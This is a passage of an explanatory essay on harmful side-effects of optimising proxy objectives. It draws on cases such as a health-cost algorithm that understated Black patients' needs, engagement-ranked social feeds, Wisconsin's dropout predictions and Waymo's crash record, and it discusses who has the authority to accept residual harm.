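# Side-effects of optimising proxy objectives in deployed systems, and who decides which are acceptable

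## Proxy objectives, side-effects and residual harm

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers build a system to raise or lower because they cannot directly measure what they want. For example, a carmaker that wants safe travel might count crashes per million miles, and a shop that wants satisfied customers might count complaints. The intended goal is what the designers or the public want from the system. "Reducing" a proxy objective means minimising a measured cost, such as crashes, complaints or spending, not relying less on proxies. This also covers objectives to be maximised, since a system that maximises sales also minimises the shortfall in sales.

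Designers use proxies mostly for practical reasons. Software that chooses among thousands of options has to score each one, so it needs a number that is available soon and cheaply for every case. A patient's health ten years from now meets none of those conditions. *Building less-flawed metrics*, a guide to designing measurements, contrasts the free, fair and immediate insight people want from a metric with the expensive, biased and out-of-date figures they often get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives designer error and high engineering costs as further reasons why the objectives of AI systems leave things out.

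A side-effect is a change that results from pursuing a proxy objective but is not counted in that objective. Some side-effects are welcome, but the word usually refers to harmful ones. An affected party is anyone who may experience a side-effect, whether or not they use the system. Any claim of harm or benefit needs a baseline, which is what would happen without the system or with the version it replaces.

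### An invented video service

Suppose a company runs a video service with two million regular viewers. Each time a viewer opens the app, a ranking model estimates how many minutes they would spend on each available clip, and the app shows the clips with the highest estimates first. Every night the company retrains the model on the day's viewing logs. The baseline is the earlier version of the app, which showed the newest clips first. The company is both the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

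The goal is for viewers to find clips they are glad to have watched. Minutes watched is a sensible proxy because people tend to abandon what bores them, and the company can easily get the figure for every viewer from its logs. To learn whether viewers were glad, it would have to ask them, and most would not answer. But minutes also accumulate when a clip delays its ending, or when the next one starts automatically after the viewer has fallen asleep. The total also doesn't measure how well viewers sleep, how varied their viewing is, or whether careful channels can earn a living. Nor does it include the injury to a man whom a popular clip falsely accuses of a crime, who is an affected party even if he has never opened the app.

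### When cost stood in for need

One well-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to score patients and select those who are expected to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and training target of one widely used product, along with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

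The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, using the previous year's insurance claims and leaving race out. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) explained that cost was used because health datasets contain costs but no variable for future health needs, and sick people generate costs. Cost was also an ordinary choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted spending.

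The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The two findings are compatible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. An accurate forecast of unequal spending therefore understated the needs of the people on whom the system spent less. The model would have passed a conventional test of predictive validity, as *Representational Veracity in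 Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. No predictive model can match the second figure, which is the one most often quoted, because it comes from ranking patients by known illness. The models the team trained on the hospital's data give a more practical measure. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted spending and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the first model and 12.1% under the second.

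The hospital's doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and confirmed that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

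After the study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, and called on it to stop using the software or produce evidence against the study. The company had said in a statement on the day of the study's release that the model was "highly predictive of cost" and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered more than any score, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019). Nobody had disputed the claim about cost, and the enrolment figures are evidence against its claim about doctors. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) later reported that algorithms aimed at the wrong target were far more common than ones that failed because their training data represented some group poorly. In 2024 Obermeyer told the Senate that many of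 the biased algorithms "remain in use today".

That same year the federal government issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that, according to Fierce Healthcare, covers risk prediction and resource allocation. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, and the US health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination. How vigorously it will do so is uncertain. As the May 2025 compliance date approached, the American College of Radiology observed that the department's reorganisation and changed priorities had made its intentions less clear.

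### Why an omitted good runs down

The health software was built to forecast spending, not to change it, and its forecasts were a poor measure of need for one group of patients. A system that acts to change the number it optimises can also do harm in another way, by drawing resources from something the number doesn't measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about when this must happen.

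Their model contains a person, a machine and a world with several goods. The person always prefers more of each good, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine receives an objective that includes only some of the goods, and it gradually changes the world to maximise that objective.

In the video service example, there are two goods, minutes watched (scored *m*) and how rested viewers are (scored *r*). Suppose the total value to viewers is *m* + *r*, the finite length of the day imposes the limit *m*² + *r*² ≤ 100, and neither score can fall below zero. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same form with four goods in a content recommendation example.) The newest-first feed starts at *m* = 2, and the new ranking model then raises only *m*.

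| Minutes watched (*m*) | Rest (*r*) | Total value (*m* + *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 5.00 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 9.80 | 1.99 | 11.79 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The company sees only the left-hand column, which improves in every row. At the start, each extra point of minutes reduces rest by about a fifth of a point, and viewers benefit overall. By *m* = 9, it reduces rest by about two points. Near *m* = 9.8, viewers are only as well off as they were with the old feed, and after that they are worse off.

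In general, if the optimisation process converges, every good that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. If some of an omitted good were left, the machine could give up a little of it, use the freed resources for a good that the objective includes and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then show that total value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. This holds for any optimisation method and whichever goods the designer chose to include.

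The result requires that value and resource use both rise continuously with every good, that the objective omit at least one good, and that the machine optimise to the limit. For any level of value, the possible states that reach that level must also form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough push in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The usual reason this would be true is diminishing returns, where each further unit of a good adds less value for the resources it uses. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so where it fails, a machine can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without permanently lowering value. The size of the loss also depends on how low the omitted good can fall. In the table, rest stops at zero, so the loss stops at 1.8 points below the start.

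The theorem describes the long run and doesn't specify when gains turn into losses. In the table, viewers benefit from the first half of the optimisation, and a company that stopped at *m* = 7 would have no reason to regret it. The theorem gives reason to expect trouble from unchecked optimisation, but measurement is needed to tell whether a particular service has reached the point where further optimisation does harm.

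The model's result changes if the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either issues a new objective or switches the machine off. Each new objective should contain the goods that currently yield the most value per unit of resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, any gain on such an objective is a real gain. For the video service, minutes are the right target up to *m* = 7.07, where the company should stop. If it had overshot to 9, it should target rest until minutes and rest are level again.

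The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The machine must not be wasteful, meaning it gives up an omitted good only to gain a counted one. Without that condition, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and it must not hinder the person from revising. In practice, the hardest requirement is knowing which good is running short. The company left out rest because it was hard to measure, and now it needs at least a rough idea of how much viewers would value a little more of it. That is still easier than writing down a complete objective in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a machine that held every omitted good constant would avoid the loss, but they expect it to be hard to build, and it is only one of several methods for limiting side-effects.

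### Kinds of side-effect

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys the undesired effects that accompany a system's intended ones, concentrating on those discovered only after release. It classifies these effects by seven properties. The classification is also worth applying to harms that designers foresaw when they released the system, because such harms feel no different to the people who bear them. Four of the properties are most directly relevant to a decision about release, and this section adds a fifth that is not on the paper's list, which is who bears the effect.

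| Property | Range | Examples from the video service |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A wasted evening; a dangerous stunt that a child copies |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A narrow feed that a reset widens; a ruined reputation |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Clips that play to a sleeping viewer; time that any viewing takes from other activities |
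| Frequency | Common or rare | A slightly later bedtime for many; sleepless nights for a few |
| Who bears it | Users or third parties | The viewer; the man in the clip |

Saisubramanian and colleagues illustrate differences in severity with two self-driving cars. One misses a construction worker's hand signals, which is serious enough to take it off the road. The other drives through puddles and soaks pedestrians. The researchers conjecture that many side-effects resemble the puddle example, serious enough to need attention but not to justify suspending the service. If so, most decisions will concern harms that a deployer could plausibly tolerate, and such decisions are harder to settle than those about severe harms. Side-effects also differ in how avoidable they are. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car must either slow down and finish its task later or splash pedestrians.

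Overall frequency can mislead, because a side-effect that is rare over all uses may still happen constantly in a small subset of them. The video service could report a negligible average loss of sleep while a few thousand people with insomnia watch until dawn. Such cases go unnoticed because of another property on the original list, observability. Viewing logs record that someone was watching at four in the morning, but not whether that person works nights or should have been asleep, so a system can record an event without identifying it as a harm.

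A side-effect also does not prove that the objective was bad. Self-driving cars in Boston, instructed not to hit obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. Nobody wanted a different objective. Their software lacked the information that edging forward startles a bird, and the developers later added it.

### Harm that pays

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to the term "side-effect" because it suggests an accident. They argue that sometimes what benefits the company behind a system harms another group, and the company knows it. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the streaming company's recommendations that exposed subscribers' private viewing records. Subscribers sued, and Netflix called off its contest. US law protects video records unusually well, and they doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise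 without that protection. In their view, screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, had not meaningfully influenced corporate decisions. They would also count the harms of building a system, such as badly paid labelling work and the mass collection of faces to train facial recognition, which an account of the finished system's actions leaves out.

The objection does not depend on what Netflix would have done under a weaker law, which is guesswork. It exposes a limit of the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single person whose values define success, and they leave combining several people's preferences to later work. In the video service example, the company sells advertising against the minute watched at two in the morning, and the viewer loses sleep. Revising the objective helps only if whoever sets it wants to include the good that was left out. The health-cost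 case looks more like an honest mistake, since the manufacturer checked the finding and worked on a repair, but its cooperation evidently did not remove similar products from the market. A useful description of a side-effect therefore includes who gains from it as well as who bears it.

### What remains after the safeguards

Safeguards rarely remove a side-effect completely. Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain after all chosen safeguards are in place, and residual harm is the harm that still occurs. Suppose the video service stops autoplaying clips after midnight, and its analysts estimate that one viewer in a thousand will still lose an hour's sleep on a given night. Across two million viewers, the residual risk includes an expected 2,000 lost hours of sleep a night. The residual harm is the sleep viewers actually lose, plus any harm from side-effects that the analysts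 did not think of and so left out of their estimate.

The repaired health algorithm also left a gap of 7,758 excess chronic conditions, about 16% of the original. This gap measures the bias remaining in the scores, and estimating how much avoidable illness resulted from that bias would require further work. Whether a hospital should use the repaired version depends on three questions that people often confuse: whether it causes harm, whether its benefits justify that harm, and who has the authority to decide.

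Whether a system causes harm is a factual question that research can answer against a stated baseline. Deciding whether the harm is worth it requires someone to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and data alone cannot determine the weights. That decision belongs to the accepting authority, the person or body entitled to decide that a system may impose a residual risk on others. Neither technical skill nor ownership of the software automatically gives someone that authority.

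The 2019 dispute mixed evidence of harm with judgements about whether the harm was acceptable and who had the authority to decide. Obermeyer and colleagues had given evidence of harm, and UnitedHealth responded by citing the accuracy of its cost predictions. An industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" if they gave up such tools. The analyst was judging the tools to be worth their harms, but gave no figures for the benefits or the harms. The New York regulators wrote that the discriminatory results "are unacceptable and are unlawful in New York", which asserted the harm, its unacceptability and their own authority together.

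The distinctions matter most when the people who gain are not the people who lose. Viewers of the video service might knowingly give up some sleep for entertainment. Even then, their tolerance of the loss would not by itself make it acceptable, and they could not consent on behalf of the man whom the clip falsely accuses.

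## Testing whether the claimed benefit is real

A company that accepts a harmful side-effect usually says that its system does more good than harm. That excuse rests on five premises:

1. The measured number improved.
2. The intended goal improved with it.
3. The system caused the improvement, compared with a realistic baseline.
4. The benefit reaches the people who bear the harm, or can compensate them.
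5. The benefit outweighs the harm.

Companies often have good evidence for the first premise and offer it as if it established all five.

Suppose the invented video service claims that its ranking model is worth some lost sleep. The company can confirm from its logs that minutes watched went up, but it would have to survey a random sample of viewers to test the second premise. To show that the model caused the improvement, it could keep a randomly chosen group on the old newest-first feed and compare them with viewers who get the model. If it only compared viewers before and after the change, it would also attribute the effects of a cold winter or a rival's collapse to the model.

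The old feed is the wrong baseline if, without the model, the company would have adopted some other ranking. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) distinguish between a recommendation that leaves the user better off than doing nothing and one that is about as good as the best option the user could have chosen alone. A pleasant restaurant across town meets the first standard but fails the second if a nearby café would have been better. Uğurel and Yabe tested their criteria in a simulation because nobody can observe what a particular person would have experienced without the recommendation. A randomised trial can estimate this on average for a group, but not for any one person.

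To support the fourth premise, the company would need separate results for viewers with insomnia and a working way to compensate the man a clip falsely accuses, since he gets nothing from other people's entertainment. On weighing the benefit against the harm, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that developers need to give affected people ways to shape the criteria, because mathematical formalism alone cannot settle what counts as safe.

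### What Twitter users said they wanted

In early 2023 Twitter ranked its main feed by predicting how likely each user was to engage with a tweet, such as by replying to it, retweeting it or lingering on it. The company had found in internal experiments that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ranking also gave users the tweets they wanted.

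Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, how it affected their view of the other side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

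Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average). They rated the political tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17), though they also reported feeling slightly happier. On this evidence, extra time on the platform came with almost no gain in what users said they wanted, and with a loss for political tweets.

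The audit captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had also influenced whom people followed, so the chronological feed was not a pure baseline. Survey answers are also proxies. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore work against a goal of exposing people to opposing views.

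A later experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, gives stronger evidence about causes. It randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on wellbeing. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. These users made up only 24% of participants and had opted out of the platform's default, so they may not react as other users would.

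Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect on their political views. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by noting that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. A company that tests its system by removing it from existing users may find no effect because the system's earlier effect has lasted.

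*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed in posts with users' personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. The researchers surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values in posts. They then correlated users' rankings of values with the rankings in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

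Part of the reason may be that people often reply to posts they object to, and published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like". Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally. If it is right, the platform was treating some users' objections as evidence of what they wanted to see.

### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

A prediction system can also be accurate without producing the benefit that justified it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk, and the department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*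 (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates nearly a decade of the system's use from state records.

The predictions sorted pupils well. Of roughly 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known, nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To test whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared pupils who scored just either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils are nearly identical, so a higher graduation rate on the high-risk side would suggest that the high-risk label had led schools to help.

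The estimated effect of the high-risk label was a rise of 4.8 percentage points in the chance of graduating. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate applies only to the 1,888 pupils near that cut-off, in districts that used the system, so it doesn't measure what the whole programme achieved.

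*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores, which may partly explain the uncertain result. It also reports that the department did not systematically collect data on the help that followed. Without those data, nobody can tell whether schools gave no extra help in response to the scores or gave help that didn't work.

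Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual risk scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils, one using all the available data, including test scores and attendance, and the other using only facts about the school and district. They tested both on another 40,000 pupils and compared the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk.

| Pupils ranked most at risk | Using individual data | Using school and district data only |
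|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The pupils identified by the individual model were at somewhat greater risk. But if help adds five percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, helping 11% of the roughly 65,000 pupils in each Wisconsin grade would produce about 360 extra graduates, whichever model is used to choose them. The school-based model needs much less personal data, and it draws attention to remedies, such as smaller classes, that a list of individual pupils would not reveal. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

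The argument depends on help adding the same amount for everyone on either list. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, the individual list would produce about 350 extra graduates and the school-based list about 290, because the individual list contains more future dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues point out that pupils on the school-based list may instead respond better to help because they are closer to graduating. The school-based list also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test were missing from it even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

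The system's errors also affected who would get help first. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils received scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach the White pupils sooner, although one of the system's purposes was to help disadvantaged groups. The scores may also have done social harm that graduation rates don't measure. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, as saying "you're already labeling them". This is one person's account of how a label can feel, so it doesn't establish how often labels discourage pupils.

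### What better prediction adds

Wisconsin is unusually segregated by income, so Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their result to less segregated places. In a later paper, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask more generally when money is better spent on prediction than on helping more people. They consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off share of a population but can examine only a limited number of people, and they measure a system's value by the fraction of the worst-off people it finds.

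Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can examine 20% of the population. Picking people at random would find 20% of the worst-off. With a model that explains 25% of the variation in people's outcomes, their formula gives 44%. Improving the model to explain 45% of the variation would raise that to 54%, while keeping the original model and examining 40% of the population would raise it to 69%.

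In this example, the extra capacity adds more than twice as much as the better model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of the first gain to the second the prediction-access ratio. They prove that, for small improvements, it is at least 1 whenever the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency can examine no more people than it is trying to find. Improving prediction adds most when an agency has almost no information about whom to help or when its model is already nearly perfect. The proofs assume bell-shaped distributions, but they found the same pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where that assumption fails.

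The ratio leaves out cost. An agency should add capacity only if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of improving prediction, is lower than the ratio. Doubling the number of caseworkers could easily cost more than twice as much as improving a model. The framework also assumes that examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, which is reasonable for job counselling but not for a fraud investigation. Timing matters as well as accuracy, as *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) emphasises, because an agency that waits for better information delays its help.

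These results are evidence against the claim that any gain in accuracy must help people, a common excuse for collecting more personal data. They also show that a fairly crude model can be far better than none.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction, such as scoring defendants before trial or job applicants before an interview. Developers generally promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The paper argues that such systems tend to fail on all three and that the developer should have to show otherwise before using one.

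They give seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A pupil may be likely to leave school because the family is moving, and tutoring won't change that. A decision can also change the outcome, as when higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.
- The measured target may differ from what the developer cares about, as when health spending stood in for health need.
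- The people in the training data may differ from the people the system judges. In some places that used one American pre-trial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detained too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. Epic, a health software company, claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicted sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63.
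- When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a system generally can't equalise every kind of error between them, and adjusting the software does nothing about the causes of the difference.
- People need a real way to contest errors, and providing one uses up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score. A proposal to give kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their own.

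To test how widely the objections apply, Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight consequential ones. They report concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. "Partial" can mean evidence from a similar system or the researchers' own analysis. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven entries are partial. The researchers reasonably attribute much of this to developers' secrecy, but missing records don't show that a system failed.

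Some economists argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case of this kind. The evidence from Wisconsin supports them, since good predictions there did not show what a school should do. But it also counts against their claim that social outcomes are hard to predict, because the system ranked pupils' risk quite well.

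The critique has more difficulty saying what should replace these systems. Human judgement is inconsistent and often biased. Fixed rules, such as an income limit for a benefit, are crude, rarely tested and open to lobbying by organised groups. Wang and colleagues accept much of this and allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They suggest simpler rules, more resources so that there is less to ration, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. A deployer could use any of these as a baseline. If a prediction system can't beat a simple rule or a lottery, it has no benefit to set against its harms.

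The critique works best as a rule that developers must supply evidence for the benefits they claim. Its eight cases show that developers often claim benefits they haven't demonstrated, and developers usually have the data that would settle the matter. The cases can't show that nearly all such systems fail, because they were chosen for being important and well documented. Wang and colleagues also set a higher standard when the stakes are higher, as when a system detains people rather than offering them holiday deals, and when people can't go elsewhere.

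### Waymo's crash record

Automated vehicles are a harder case for critics, because a company has measured a benefit close to the one the public wants. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers.

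Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections that led to a reported injury than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). They had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists each. Across all crash types, they had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. None of the eleven types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

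These figures depend on the human crash rate used for comparison. The researchers used human crashes in the same cities and on similar roads, which is much fairer than using a national average that includes rural highways. Police never hear about many minor human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own to the federal regulator, so the researchers had to estimate the unreported human injuries. An error in that estimate would matter less for airbag crashes, which are less likely to go unreported.

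The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, speeding or driving old cars without automatic braking. That average is the right comparison if a driverless taxi replaces an average car trip. If it replaces a sober taxi driver in a new car, the benefit is probably smaller. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested how much the age of the cars matters, using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, although the comparison did not isolate sober or professional drivers.

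Deaths are harder to measure. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would produce fewer than one. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that average. The injury results make fewer deaths likely, but rare failures could still cause deaths that minor crashes don't predict.

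### What a crash rate omits

Crash comparisons miss the harm a driverless car can do without hitting anything. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which Waymo and Cruise driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. If a stopped car delays a fire engine and someone dies in the fire, the death doesn't appear in the car's crash record. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. In Austin, the school district reported that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in the autumn of 2025. No child was hit, so a crash comparison would leave these incidents out, although Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem.

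Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated-vehicle safety, argues that a better average safety record is not enough to call a vehicle safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he wrote with the lawyer William Widen, argues that safety also includes obeying the law, avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A human driver who runs a red light is still to blame, even after twenty years without a crash. Koopman also says that fleets have driven too few miles to show whether they reduce deaths, and that new software can introduce dangers that were absent from earlier driving.

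Waymo's results show no sign that the company made passengers safer by moving risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, who seem to have benefited too. But the results cover broad groups, so a fault that affects children near school buses might not show up in them. The crash record is good evidence that the service prevents injuries, but it doesn't excuse a specific fault that the company could fix while keeping that benefit. Whether a net saving of lives can justify moving risk onto other people is a separate moral question.

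### The cost of waiting

The strongest reply to demands for more evidence is that people also die during the delay. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Groves, 2017), compares allowing automated cars in the United States once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of futures modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. In the model, the cars spread sooner and could keep improving after release.

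About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and caused 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, each year of delay would lead to about 400 more deaths. If they caused 10% more deaths per mile, each year of delay would prevent about 400. The argument against delay assumes that the cars are safer, so it can't be used to show that they are.

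It also assumes that automated trips replace human driving. If they mostly replace bus journeys, or add trips that nobody would otherwise have made, they prevent fewer deaths and may cause more. And it assumes that early release doesn't set the technology back, but a serious failure can delay the benefits for longer than a cautious start would have. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

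Where those conditions hold, as they now seem to for injuries in the cities where Waymo has published results, a regulator who holds back the service should take into account the people likely to be hurt in the meantime. This argument is much weaker for a feed ranking or a dropout score whose benefit nobody has shown, because nobody knows whether waiting does any harm. Even for Waymo, it applies only to measures that would reduce driverless miles. A city can, for example, require the company to keep its cars out of the way of fire engines while the taxis keep running.

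## Finding side-effects before release

Before release, developers can look for uncounted harms, such as a delayed fire engine, by analysing the design on paper, asking the people it may affect, and testing the system. This mostly produces a list of ways the system could do harm. The company can then measure those harms, design them out or hold back the release.

### Losses without a broken part

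NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a well-known case of a system that destroyed itself while working as designed. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the legs unfolded during the descent and shook sensors in the footpads, and the software treated their signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The craft hit the ground at about 80 km/h. The legs, sensors and software all met their specifications, so engineers who checked each one for faults would have found nothing wrong.

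System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance. Its originator, Nancy Leveson, describes it with John Thomas in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The premise is that accidents come from inadequate control, which can involve broken parts or working parts that interact badly. A controller is anything that directs something else, such as a program, a manager or a regulator. The invented video service can illustrate the method's four steps.

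Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be a death, an injury, a damaged reputation, a leak of private information or anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the video service, the losses might be lost sleep, a ruined reputation and the exposure of a viewer's private life. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Defining hazards as system states focuses the analysis on what designers can influence. The builders of a nuclear plant can't choose the direction of the wind, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. The video service's three hazards are continuing to play clips to someone who has fallen asleep, promoting a false accusation against an identifiable person, and revealing one person's viewing to another. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, for example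 that the service must not keep playing clips to a sleeping viewer.

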